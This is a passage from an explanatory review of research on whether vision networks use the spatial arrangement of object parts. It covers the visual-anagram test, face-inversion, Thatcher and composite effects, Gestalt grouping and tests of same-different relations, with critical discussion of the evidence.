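The three transformers are the same size, so the large differences between them must come from training. The stylised ResNet-50 did worse than the ordinary one even though its shape bias is much higher. Wen and colleagues found that networks trained with stylised pictures often relied on a small feature that survives the repainting, such as an owl's eye. But when they trained ResNet-50 on both ordinary photographs and stylised pictures, it scored 73.3%, slightly better than the ordinary version. Stylised training therefore seems to do little for this ability, and may harm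 it only when the network never sees ordinary photographs.

A ResNet-50 trained with 1,000 extra categories, one for scrambled pictures of each ordinary category, found the intact picture 98.6% of the time and still classified 77.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. A convolutional network can evidently learn to tell intact pictures from scrambled ones when training requires it.

However, a network could learn to recognise the look of synthetic pictures instead of the arrangement of parts. The main test has the same problem, because the two scrambled pictures come from one algorithm and may share artefacts that the photograph lacks. Noticing that a picture is scrambled is also different from using the arrangement of its parts to decide what it shows. The masked autoencoder beat people at noticing scrambling, but Doshi and colleagues found that masked-autoencoder training alone was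 not enough to produce the internal changes they associate with strong configural processing.

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided synthetic pictures by shuffling the patches of real photographs. They measured how similar a network's response to a photograph was to its responses to shifted, rotated or resized copies, then subtracted the similarity to its responses to shuffled copies. A perfect score of 1 would mean that shifting, rotating or resizing made no difference to the response and that shuffling changed it completely. All 92 networks had low to modest scores. Stylised training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.21 to 0.81 but its score on this measure only from 0.242 to 0.250. However, sensitivity to rotation also lowers a network's score, and people are sensitive to rotation too, as the experiments with upside-down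 faces show.

### Two animals from the same 16 pieces

Visual anagrams test arrangement more directly. The same square pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another, so an observer can't identify the animal from the pieces alone. Doshi and colleagues made their anagrams by adapting a method that Daniel Geng, Inbum Park and Andrew Owens published in 2024.

The method uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it to produce a picture that fits a text prompt. At each step, the model looks at the unfinished picture and estimates the noise in it, given the prompt for a wolf. The program then rearranges the pieces and has the model estimate the noise again, given the prompt for an elephant. It puts the second estimate back into the original order and adds it to the first:

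combined estimate = N(z, wolf) + P⁻¹[N(P[z], elephant)]

Here z is the unfinished picture, N is the model's estimate of the noise, P rearranges the pieces and P⁻¹ reverses the rearrangement. Removing the combined noise brings the picture a little closer to a wolf with the pieces in one order and to an elephant with them in the other. After many such steps, the program enlarges the picture and cuts it into a 4-by-4 grid of pieces, each 64 pixels wide. The prompts describe an animal in plain black paint on a grey background, so that texture and colour don't help identify it.

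There are nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The main set has 72 pairs, which matches the 9 × 8 ways of choosing a first animal and a different second one. The Configural Shape Score, or CSS, is

CSS = pairs in which the network recognises both animals / all pairs

A network that picks one of the nine animals at random has a 1/9 chance of being right about each picture, so its expected CSS is 1/81, or about 1.2%. A classifier that ignores how the pieces are arranged must give both pictures in a pair the same answer, so it can never be right about both. It could recognise one animal in every pair, for an accuracy of 50%, and still have a CSS of zero. A network that recognised both animals in half the pairs and neither in the rest would also have an accuracy of 50%, but its CSS would be 50%.

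A network has to give correct answers to score well on CSS, so its score doesn't rise merely because it gets worse at recognising texture, as its shape bias can.

### Which networks recognise both animals?

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The table shows a selection, with the number of pairs worked out from the percentages.

| Network | Training | Pairs recognised, out of 72 | CSS |
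|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | labels | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet-9 | labels | 2 | 2.8% |
| BagNet-33 | labels | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | labels | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP-G/14, a much larger transformer | images with captions | 56 | 77.8% |

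The labelled ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are similarly accurate on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), but SigLIP recognises more than three times as many pairs. This is good evidence that accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to how a network uses arrangement. It also fits the earlier finding that a classifier can do well on ImageNet with hardly any information about where the patches are.

With only 72 pairs, a difference of one or two pairs means very little. Doshi and colleagues therefore made a set of 1,440 pairs and tested all 86 networks again. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99, so the ranking does not depend on a few unusual pictures. The new set uses the same method, however, so it doesn't test whether the ranking holds for other kinds of object or picture.

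In a similar test, people saw all 144 pictures one at a time in random order, each for three quarters of a second. Half a second of visual noise followed each picture to stop them from continuing to see it, and they then chose one of nine animal icons. Doshi and colleagues report that the best networks approached the human score. They plot that score as a line on a graph, but the text gives neither the figure nor the number of participants. They also describe the experiment as small and the baseline as approximate. The results support the claim that the best networks are in the same range as people, but they don't allow a precise comparison.

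Rearranging the pieces also changes what appears where they meet, so a network could perhaps tell the two animals apart by the seams alone. The BagNets help test this because their small windows can cover a seam between two pieces but not the whole animal. They recognised at most four pairs, so details at the seams are evidently not enough, at least for windows up to 33 pixels wide.

Doshi and colleagues trim each picture from 256 to 224 pixels wide before testing it, which removes 16 pixels from every side. A piece at the edge of the wolf loses some of its content but may regain it when moved to the middle of the elephant, so the two pictures do not contain exactly the same pieces. The BagNets are a check on this problem too, because they were tested on the same trimmed pictures and gained almost nothing from the difference.

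### From similar pieces to similar animals

To find out where in a network the arrangement starts to matter, Doshi and colleagues compared its responses to three kinds of picture pair, with 60 pairs of each:

- the same pieces and different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant that form an anagram
- different pieces and different animals
- different pieces and the same animal, such as two wolves from different anagrams

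In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures made from the same pieces produced the most similar responses, whichever animals they showed. Just past the middle of the network, responses to two pictures of the same animal began to be more similar than responses to pictures of different animals. By the last layers, similarity depended only on the animal. This change never occurred in ResNet-50. Even in its final layer, the response to a wolf was more similar to the response to an elephant made from the same pieces than to the response to another wolf.

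Doshi and colleagues calculated two quantities for the final layer of every network. The influence of the pieces is how much more similarly the layer represents pictures of two different animals when they share pieces. The influence of the category is how much more similarly it represents two pictures when they show the same animal. Across the networks, CSS correlated at −0.70 with the influence of the pieces and 0.80 with the influence of the category. These correlations are partly expected, because a network that labels both pictures correctly must somehow separate them before it produces a label. The layer-by-layer comparison is more informative, because it shows that the successful network represents the pieces in its early layers and what they form only in later ones.

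### Restricting what each patch can attend to

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, so an experimenter can control which patches affect one another. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which cuts a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide and so much smaller than the 64-pixel pieces of the anagram. They restricted attention in one layer at a time, letting each patch attend either only to patches within one or two steps on the grid or only to those further away. They did not restrict the class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches for the final answer.

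Limiting attention to nearby patches greatly reduced CSS, especially when the limit was applied in the middle layers. Limiting it to distant patches made little or no difference. The ViT-B/16 trained with labels depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues then blocked long-range attention in every layer before or after a chosen point, in four sizes of DINOv2. The middle layers again mattered most.

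This experiment shows what the network needs to answer, which a probe or a comparison of responses cannot do. But "distant" here means more than two patches, or 28 pixels, away, and each piece of the anagram is 64 pixels wide. Much of the blocked attention would have been between patches of the same piece, so the loss may come partly from failing to recognise what is inside each piece. Restricting attention could also damage object recognition in general, even for objects that the network can identify from their parts. Blocking attention only between different pieces, and also measuring the effect on ordinary photographs, would separate these explanations.

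### Do relative positions help?

The way a transformer represents position also seems to matter. The standard ViT-B/16 has a learned code for each place in the image. Other versions represent how far apart two patches are. Rotary position embedding, for example, turns each patch's vector through an angle that depends on its position before the model compares it with other vectors. The angles for positions 3 and 5 differ by the same amount as the angles for positions 10 and 12, so position affects the comparison only through the distance between the patches.

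Doshi and colleagues tested five alternatives to the standard position codes in networks trained on labels. One relative code raised CSS from 23.6% to 38.9%, and four versions using rotary codes scored between 48.6% and 52.8%. If the networks were otherwise trained alike, changing the position code can more than double the score.

The result is also a reason not to attribute high scores only to training without labels or with captions. The group's conference abstract, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), says that transformers trained on labels fail the anagram test, but the versions with rotary codes recognised about half the pairs. Relative codes are not essential either, since DINOv2, which uses learned codes for each position (*What DINO saw*, 2026), did better than any of the rotary versions. Comparing DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, which uses rotary codes,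 would be informative, although the two differ in other ways too.

Doshi and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 learns to use arrangement because of its training task. A "student" network receives a small crop of an image and has to match the output of a "teacher" network that is given a larger one. To do this well, the student must relate a part to the rest of the picture. Training on captions might have a similar effect, since they describe the whole image. This is plausible, but the networks were also trained on different pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. A network could also match a crop of a wolf's ear to a picture of a wolf by learning which parts occur together, without learning where they go.

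The group's follow-up, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, found that DINOv2 preserved the two-dimensional layout of the patches while a label-trained transformer mostly lost it, as described earlier. It also reports that attention in both networks depends mainly on the patches' content, but that DINOv2 makes more use of combinations of content and position. The content also changes more from layer to layer in DINOv2. In the label-trained network it stays much the same, as if the network were refining its representation of an eye without relating the eye to a face.

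The paper proposes that recognising wholes requires both a preserved layout and content that absorbs information from elsewhere in the object. The proposal fits the anagram results, but it is based on a comparison of two networks that differ in training, and finding both properties in the more successful network doesn't show that they cause its success. The attention experiment gives causal evidence for the exchange of information between patches. Researchers could test whether a preserved layout is also necessary by flattening DINOv2's layout in the middle layers and measuring CSS again.

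### Shape bias and robustness

CSS and shape bias are related but clearly different. They correlated at 0.64 across the 86 networks, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylised images, training on images altered to mislead the network, and keeping only the most active units in each layer all raised shape bias considerably, but each had at most a modest effect on CSS.

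Doshi and colleagues used a corrected form of shape bias that takes accuracy into account:

corrected shape bias = √(shape answers / (shape + texture answers)) × √(shape answers / all trials)

The correction reduces the problem with the ordinary ratio. Kim and colleagues' two hypothetical models have the same ordinary shape bias, but the corrected score is 0.25 for the model that recognises hardly anything and 0.80 for the other. So the difference between shape bias and CSS isn't due only to the flaw in the ordinary ratio.

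CSS also predicted performance on several other tests better than corrected shape bias did:

| Test | Correlation with CSS | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy pictures | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Reliance on the object instead of the background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Reliance on phase, which carries the positions of edges | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Range of coarse and fine detail used to recognise objects | 0.83 | 0.55 |

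These correlations don't show that using arrangement makes a network robust. Newer networks with more training data may do better on most tests. The statistical comparison also treats the 86 networks as independent, but they include eight versions of DINOv2 and ten ResNet-50s that differ only in one training setting. The evidence is therefore weaker than the very small p-values suggest. A much more convincing experiment would raise CSS while holding the data and design constant, then measure robustness.

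### What could a high score mean?

The pieces of an anagram are squares from a grid, not natural parts such as ears and legs. Four neighbouring pieces may together form a wolf's head, which disappears when they move apart. A network could therefore recognise both animals by detecting heads, while ignoring where a head is relative to the legs. It would still be relying only on parts, but larger ones. The BagNets' failure doesn't rule this out, because their 33-pixel window is much too small to contain a head made from several 64-pixel pieces.

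The Frankenstein silhouettes can help here because they keep the head whole but change its relation to the legs. If a network with a high CSS became worse at recognising animals when one half was flipped, it would be using arrangement at a larger scale. If it didn't, it might have learned only large parts and not how they are arranged. A fair comparison between the two tests would need Frankenstein photographs as well as silhouettes.

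A network could also score high with only a fixed-arrangement concept. A detailed template of a wolf would match the wolf but not the elephant, even though both contain the same pieces. The network needn't represent "above" or "in front of" as a relation that could apply to unfamiliar parts. Doshi and colleagues don't claim that networks represent relations this way, and they say their test doesn't examine how networks combine an object's separate parts.

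The pictures also cover a narrow range. All nine categories are animals, and the pictures share one style, limited to what the diffusion model can draw. Doshi and colleagues reply that even networks with low scores often recognise individual pictures, so the style can't be the main cause of failure. That is reasonable, since we would expect a parts-only classifier to recognise one picture in a pair and miss the other. But we don't know whether the ranking would be the same for chairs, vehicles or faces.

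Comparisons between networks also depend on how each one gives its answer. Most had a final classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and Doshi and colleagues took the highest score among each animal's categories. "Lizard" has 11 categories and "bunny" has three, so "lizard" had more chances to get the highest score. SigLIP instead compared each picture with written descriptions of the animals. Changing such descriptions can greatly alter the results, as it did for CLIP's shape bias. A difference of a few points between SigLIP and DINOv2 would therefore mean little. The much larger gap between these networks and ResNet-50 is harder to explain by how they give their answers, especially as ResNet-50's internal responses also continued to depend on the pieces.

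### Keeping the arrangement and removing the parts

More recent research is also mixed. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that studies increasingly find human-like shape processing in vision models. But in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) still found a large difference between humans and CNNs using roughly the opposite of the anagram test. They kept an object's outline in place but broke it into short lines or dots, which removes most of the recognisable parts.

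Fifty people and 1,038 networks sorted images into 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. Both groups classified the original colour photographs perfectly. On fragmented outlines, people were correct about 20% to 80% of the time, depending on how much of the outline remained. Most networks did only slightly better than the 8% expected from guessing, and every network did far worse than people.

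Some networks struggled even with complete outlines, so unfamiliarity with line drawings probably explains part of the difference. A network trained on photographs may have seen far fewer drawings than a person has. Still, the experiment shows that a network could succeed with anagrams, combining 16 detailed pieces into an animal, and yet fail to recognise an object when its pieces are replaced by dots in the same arrangement.

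## Do networks show the same whole-over-part effects as people?

Networks show some of these effects, depending largely on what they were trained to do. Convolutional networks trained to identify faces show inversion, Thatcher and composite effects. Networks trained on object categories mostly don't. Unlike people, they are also no more sensitive to a change in a large shape than to a change in the small shapes that form it. But showing the same effect as people doesn't always mean a network has learned how parts are arranged. Training on upright pictures is enough to produce an inversion effect, even in a network that ignores arrangement.

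### Measuring an effect in a network

Some experimenters measure a network's accuracy, as they would a person's, but more often experimenters compare its internal responses to two pictures. They record one layer's activity for each picture as a list of numbers, then calculate how different the two lists are. If people easily tell two pictures apart, a network that represents pictures similarly to people should produce very different lists for them.

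Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists. Cosine similarity compares their directions and ignores their lengths. The choice of measure can change the result of an experiment. Suppose a layer responds to two pictures with (1, 0) and (0, 1), and adding the same corner to both pictures adds (1, 1) to each response. The responses become (2, 1) and (1, 2). The Euclidean distance between them is still 1.41, but their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.8. Measured by cosine similarity, the corner has made the pictures more alike, although it did not interact with anything in them.

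Tests of face recognition often convert similarities into a score called the AUC. This is the probability that a random pair of pictures of the same person produces more similar responses than a random pair of pictures of different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1.

### Upside-down faces, cars and birds

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found an inversion effect in convolutional networks trained to recognise individual faces. Networks trained on objects did not show it, even when they had also learned to detect faces and had the same amount of experience with them. The effect evidently required training to tell faces apart, not just exposure to them. A network trained to distinguish cars did worse on inverted cars, and networks trained on inverted faces did worse on upright ones.

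In *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption*, Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham (2024) retrained four versions of an object network, each on 30 categories of either objects, bird species, individual birds or individual people's faces. Each version showed an inversion effect only for the kind of picture it was retrained on. The effect was about as large for individual birds as for faces, and much smaller for bird species and objects.

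This result bears on Diamond and Carey's finding that dog experts show a large inversion effect for dogs. Many psychologists have taken such findings as evidence that experts use one general mechanism for faces and other things. Yovel and colleagues show that separate, specialised systems could produce the same pattern. They also doubt that the effect requires configural processing, because their pictures of individual birds had no clear face-like arrangement of parts. They attribute the effect to poor generalisation, in which a network that has learned fine distinctions between upright pictures cannot apply them to an orientation it was not trained on.

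In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 networks on different numbers of upright photographs of white adults. They then tested whether each network could match new photographs of white people.

| Training photographs | AUC for upright faces minus AUC for inverted faces |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.001 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.006 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.018 |
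| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.180 |

The effect grew because the networks became much better with upright faces while their performance on inverted ones levelled off. Studies of children show a similar pattern. Guy and colleagues conclude that experience alone can produce the effect in an artificial system, but they do not claim that experience is the only cause in people. Duchaine (2023) concludes from human evidence that evolved mechanisms and experience both contribute.

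Yovel and colleagues had reported that the amount of training did not change the size of the effect. Their smallest training set had 3,000 pictures, so they did not test the range in which Guy and colleagues found almost no effect. But this does not explain why the effect doubled between the last two rows of the table.

The inversion effect can also differ in size between networks and people. According to the conference abstract *A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect*, a standard network recognised inverted faces barely better than chance, whereas people still recognise many of them. A second network received pictures transformed in roughly the way the brain maps the visual field onto the cortex, and it recognised 50% of familiar faces upside down. Turning a face mostly shifts its features along this map, but the map has edges, so some features end up on the other side of their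 neighbours. Inversion therefore disrupts the arrangement of features in this network, unlike in the one that simply lacks experience of inverted features.

### Thatcher faces

Inverting a face changes the orientation of every part, so a network may fail because the parts are unfamiliar. The Thatcher illusion provides a better test when experimenters measure distances. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, compared each of 20 faces with a version in which the eyes and mouth were upside down, and calculated

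Thatcher index = (upright distance − inverted distance) / (upright distance + inverted distance)

The upright distance is the distance between the network's responses to the normal and altered faces when both are upright. The inverted distance is the same measure when both are upside down. If the upright distance is 3 and the inverted distance is 1, the index is 0.5. A positive index means the alteration matters more in an upright face, as it does for people.

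A bag-of-features classifier that averages small patches should have an index of about zero. The alteration replaces upright eyes with inverted ones in an upright face and does the reverse in an inverted face, so both changes involve the same two sets of features and produce the same distance. A positive index is therefore harder to get from parts alone than an inversion effect. It is still possible if later layers combine the features non-linearly, because the unfamiliar patches in the rest of an inverted face could weaken the network's response to the eyes. A fixed template of an upright face would also produce a positive index, because the eyes of an inverted face are in the wrong place to match it, whichever way up they are.

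In VGG-Face, a network trained to identify faces, the index of the Thatcher effect rose steadily through the layers and stayed high at the end. In VGG-16, which has the same design but learned object categories, the index was positive in some middle layers and slightly negative in the last two. An untrained VGG-16 showed no effect. Jacob and colleagues count an effect as present only if it appears in the last layer, and by that rule only one of their five object-trained networks showed the Thatcher effect. Their abstract is therefore too generous in listing it among the effects that object training produces.

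Image generators also respond to altered faces somewhat as people do. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) tested 25 image and video generators on 140 faces and their altered versions, both upright and upside down. Most of these generators learn to recover a picture from a noisy copy, so Fukiage measured how much the alteration increased their prediction error. People rated each picture's naturalness from 1 to 5. The alteration lowered people's ratings and raised the generators' error far more when the faces were upright. For the best generator, the increase in error correlated at 0.84 with the drop in people's ratings. Part of this correlation must come from the overall difference between upright and inverted pairs, so it overstates how well the generator predicts people's reactions to particular faces.

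A generator that predicted each feature independently should prefer the altered version of an inverted face, because the eyes in that version are the right way up. Fukiage instead describes the generators' response as a weaker penalty. This suggests that the surrounding face affected their predictions, although a template could still explain the response.

The best generators also agreed with people more closely than 12 image encoders did, including DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP 2, even though Fukiage chose the most favourable layer of each encoder. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the encoders' scores measured only how different the two pictures were, while the generators' scores could also indicate which one was less natural.

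### Composite faces and parts of faces

In *Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing of Faces and Non-Face Line Patterns*, Akbari and Dobs (2025) tested three versions of VGG-16 on the composite task: one trained to recognize 423 object categories, one trained to recognize 1,714 people's faces, and one untrained. They compared each network's responses to two pictures with the same top half and different bottom halves. If a network combines the halves, its responses should be less similar when the halves are aligned than when they are misaligned.

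Only the face-trained network showed the composite effect for faces, mainly in its later layers, and inversion disrupted it. Both trained networks showed the effect for unfamiliar line patterns, in earlier layers and regardless of orientation. The 29 people tested showed effects of similar size for faces and line patterns. Akbari and Dobs conclude that the networks have two mechanisms and conjecture that people do too. For the line patterns, a simpler explanation may be that aligned lines form new local shapes where the halves meet, which a network could detect as parts.

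The effect for faces is hard to explain by upright training alone, because the faces are upright in both aligned and misaligned pairs, and the bottom halves differ by the same amount. A network that averaged the features of small patches would respond about equally to the difference in both cases, apart from any effects of the seam. But a template with separate detectors for each part could show the effect even if the two halves didn't interact. Sliding the bottom half sideways moves the mouth away from its detector, so changing the mouth alters the network's response less.

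The network also had no instruction to ignore the bottom half. Akbari and Dobs compared the responses that whole pictures produced in the network, whereas people are asked to judge only the top half and are still influenced by the bottom. The human result is therefore stronger evidence of holistic processing. A closer test would train a readout on misaligned faces to match top halves from the network's activity, then measure whether it made more errors on aligned faces.

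Part-whole tests on networks seem to be rarer. In *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing*, Tan and Poggio (2016) reproduced the part-whole, composite and inversion effects in a model of the primate visual system by varying one property, the tuning size of its units, which is roughly how much of a face each unit's preferred pattern covers. An earlier version, *Neural tuning size is a key factor underlying holistic face processing* (2014), reports that reducing the tuning size abolished the composite effect. Units with a large tuning size produced the effect even when their preferred patterns did not cover the whole face, and a single such unit was enough.

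A unit of this kind matches a large piece of a face against a stored pattern, so a fixed-arrangement concept can produce all three effects. But the part-whole and composite effects are harder to get from a strict bag of small features.

*Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* tested two networks trained to identify faces by changing the distance between the eyes, or between the nose and mouth, and comparing the effect with that of replacing the eyes or mouth with someone else's. Both networks responded to both kinds of change, but more strongly to changes in spacing, so their responses depended on more than which features were present. The difference in strength is less informative, because it depends on how far the features were moved and how different the replacements were. Greater sensitivity to spacing isn't necessarily more human-like either, since people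 recognise familiar faces despite large changes in spacing.

### Which other effects do networks show?

Jacob and colleagues tested networks for a wide range of effects known from experiments on people and monkeys. They measured most of these effects using distances between the networks' internal responses. They used accuracy to measure the effect of an unusual background, and the activity of individual units to test responses to several objects and selectivity for shapes and textures. The table shows how many of their five object-trained networks had each effect in the last layer, and whether an untrained VGG-16 had it.

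| Effect | Untrained | Trained, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered features matter more in upright faces (Thatcher) | no | 1 |
| Left-right mirror images seem more alike than top-bottom ones | no | 5 |
| An unusual background makes an object harder to recognise | no | 5 |
| The response to several objects is near the average of the separate responses | no | 5 |
| Units that are selective for shapes are also selective for textures | yes | 5 |
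| Differences in length matter in proportion to the lengths (Weber's law) | no | 5 |
| Responses depend on the relative size of two parts | yes | 5 |
| A pattern's shape is separated from the shape of its surface | no | 0 |
| Differences in three-dimensional shape stand out | no | 0 |
| Partly hidden objects seem similar to complete ones | no | 0 |
| Changing which object is in front makes little difference | no | 0 |
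| Objects divide at their natural joints | no | 0 |
| Changes in a large shape stand out more than changes in the small shapes forming it | yes | 0 |

The last row concerns figures like Navon's letters. Training reversed the effect, so the networks' final responses depended more on the small shapes. Jacob and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this happens because ImageNet includes about 90 dog breeds, which networks must distinguish by fine detail. The untrained network showed the effect even though it cannot have learned any concept of the large shape. Its design alone made changes to the large shape produce a larger difference than changes to the small ones, which is a reason for caution about such comparisons.

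All five networks passed the test of relative size, which is a relation between parts, but the effect was far weaker in VGG-16 than in monkey neurons. It also appeared only after Jacob and colleagues followed the monkey study's procedure and selected the 7% of cases in which the sizes of the two parts interacted most. The background effect doesn't require a network to represent how parts are arranged, because a bag of features includes patches of the background. VGG-16's accuracy fell by 27 percentage points with unusual backgrounds, about twice the loss found in people.

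### Lines and dots

Gestalt grouping is the tendency to perceive separate elements as a unit. One example is configural superiority, in which adding the same corner to several lines makes it easier to find the line that differs from the rest. Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, tested 16 networks for this effect by measuring whether the added context increased the Euclidean distance between a network's responses to two pictures.

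The test started with pictures of single dots in different places. Adding the same one or two dots to each picture made the pictures differ in the dots' spacing, the angle between them or whether they formed a line. People tell the pictures apart faster with these added dots. In the output layer, all the convolutional networks trained on labels showed a benefit from spacing and from forming a line, and half also showed one from angle. The effects had the same order of size as in people.

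The results were less human-like with the line figures that Pomerantz and colleagues had used in 1977. Three of the five sets that help people most also helped every network trained on labels, but only three networks benefited from all five. Almost every network also benefited from at least one of the sets in which the added context slows people most. Three of the four networks trained without labels showed the opposite effect from people. Two of these were versions of the original DINO, the predecessor of the DINOv2 networks that did well on visual anagrams. Since Biscione and Bowers did not test DINOv2, we can't tell whether newer training removes the problem or the two tests measure different abilities.

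Familiarity with triangles did not seem to explain the successes, because most networks still showed the benefit when the added lines formed an unfamiliar figure. Many of the effects were weaker under cosine similarity, and some reversed. Cosine similarity can rise simply because the pictures share something new, as the example with the added corner shows. Euclidean distance is therefore the better measure here. Biscione and Bowers also prefer it, arguing that networks use both the size and direction of their responses.

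A configural superiority effect is hard to explain by the orientation of the training pictures, because the same context is added to both pictures and neither is upside down. In a linear bag of small features, adding the same context to both pictures would not change the difference between them. A positive effect therefore requires some unit to respond to the line and its context together, though that unit could be detecting a triangle as one large part.

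In most networks, the effect appeared only in the output layer, and middle layers often showed the reverse. Biscione and Bowers consider this a serious difference from people, who are usually thought to group elements before they recognise an object. Their judgement depends on how well a network's layers correspond to stages of human vision, which is uncertain.

*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024) has since made such tests easier to run. It provides pictures based on 30 psychological findings and three ways to measure a network's response. Researchers can compare internal responses, have the network classify altered pictures, or train a probe to extract an answer from its activity.

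*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave vision-language models 22 tests from this collection, alongside clinical tests designed for people. They covered grouping, the completion of partly hidden shapes, and changes in the relations between an object's parts. Errors on such tests are harder to interpret than distances in an image network, because a model may represent an arrangement correctly but fail to use it in its answer.

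### What does a match prove?

Dobs and colleagues use the matches between networks and people to study why people show these effects. They argue that if a network trained only to identify faces shows an inversion effect, then people do not need a special mechanism for faces to show one. This is a sound argument about what is sufficient to produce the effect, but it does not show that people's inversion effect arises in the same way.

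In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues (2023) object to the wider claim that deep networks are the best models of human vision. They think this claim relies too much on how accurately networks classify photographs and how well they predict people's errors and brain activity. A network can make good predictions about ordinary photographs while using different information than people do. They want researchers to test networks by manipulating specific features of a picture. Networks often fail these tests.

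In a published reply, Martin Schrimpf and others object that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative models and avoid the public benchmarks that would allow a comparison. This is a reasonable argument against calling another kind of model better. But the best available model can still be wrong about how people see, and a benchmark of ordinary photographs cannot show whether the model uses the arrangement of parts.

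Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, argue that networks can express many different hypotheses about vision. The results for faces and anagrams support this view, since networks of the same design can behave very differently after different training. A failure by VGG-16 is therefore evidence against VGG-16 as a model of people, but only weak evidence against networks in general. A success is likewise evidence mainly for the network tested. If one network matches people's inversion effect and another matches their composite effect, neither may explain both.

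Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value deep networks because the networks can represent the broad range of human perception as well as individual effects. In their response to the replies, Bowers and colleagues say they do not want researchers to abandon networks, but argue that models should explain vision, not just predict responses. They are right that adding up successes can hide important failures. For example, Jacob and colleagues' networks all pass six of the 13 tests, but few of those six concern how parts are arranged.

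Some critics accept the failures and blame the training. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, recommend tasks closer to those that biological vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled actions. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that networks' strategies are becoming less like people's as the networks grow larger and more accurate, and call for better data and learning algorithms. The anagram results are more encouraging about arrangement, since some newer networks did far better than ResNet-50. But those networks have not yet been tested for the composite, part-whole and configural superiority effects found in people.

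## Can networks apply a relation to parts they have not seen?

Some networks can apply a relation to parts they have not seen, depending on the relation and their training. Convolutional networks that learn to label two shapes "same" or "different" often fail when the shapes change. But other convolutional networks can recognise a layout made of unfamiliar letters, and a transformer trained on pairs of squiggles can tell whether two photographed objects are the same.

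### Why the parts have to change

To test whether a network has learned a relational concept or a template, an experimenter has to keep the relation and change the parts, as with the face made of two buttons and a zip.

Suppose a network is trained to label pairs drawn from 20 shapes as "same" or "different". It could memorise the 20 identical pairs and answer "different" to everything else. It would still answer correctly on new pictures of those shapes, even with the shapes in new places, but it would call two copies of a 21st shape "different" because it would have no stored pair to match them.

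Sameness is a relation but not an arrangement, because whether two shapes are the same does not depend on where they are. A network could therefore fail to learn "same" and still learn "above" or "inside".

### Sameness, enclosure and number of sides

In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues retrained AlexNet and ResNet-50, which had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, on three relations:

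- **Same or different.** Each picture showed two blob-like outlines from a set of 20, in random positions and sizes. The network had to decide whether they had the same shape.
- **Inside or outside.** A red dot was either inside or outside the only closed outline, which appeared among 22 open fragments.
- **More or fewer sides.** Each picture showed two polygons with three to five sides, one of them marked with a red dot. The network had to decide whether the marked polygon had more sides than the other.

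They retrained only the weights that feed AlexNet's final layer to test whether the network already had the features it needed. In a separate test, they retrained all its weights to see whether it could learn those features. With ResNet-50, they ran only the test that retrained all the weights. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Test pictures | AlexNet, final layer | AlexNet, all weights | ResNet-50, all weights |
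|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different: training shapes | 54.4% | 82.2% | 56.0% |
| New blobs | not tested | 58% | 45% |
| Rectangles | not tested | 50% | 50% |
| Inside or outside: training type | 51.0% | 74.0% | 99.8% |
| Outlines drawn through more points | not tested | 63% | 76.7% |
| Squares | not tested | 65% | 59.7% |
| Much larger outlines | not tested | 57% | 60.0% |
| More or fewer sides: 3 to 5 sides | 84.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
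| 6 to 10 sides | 51% | 50% | 50% |

AlexNet scored 82.2% on the original shapes, but when the shapes changed, it answered "same" to every pair of rectangles. Each same-different transfer test had only 60 pictures, so the scores of 58% and 45% are consistent with guessing. ResNet-50's 76.7% on the redrawn outlines is clearly better than guessing, so it did transfer something about enclosure, though its score was far below the 99.8% it reached in training.

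Baker, Garrigan and colleagues tested what AlexNet had learned about enclosure by moving the dot to every position in a picture. The network classified the dot as "inside" at nearly all positions inside the outline, but also at many outside it. Neither enclosure nor distance from a line could explain the pattern.

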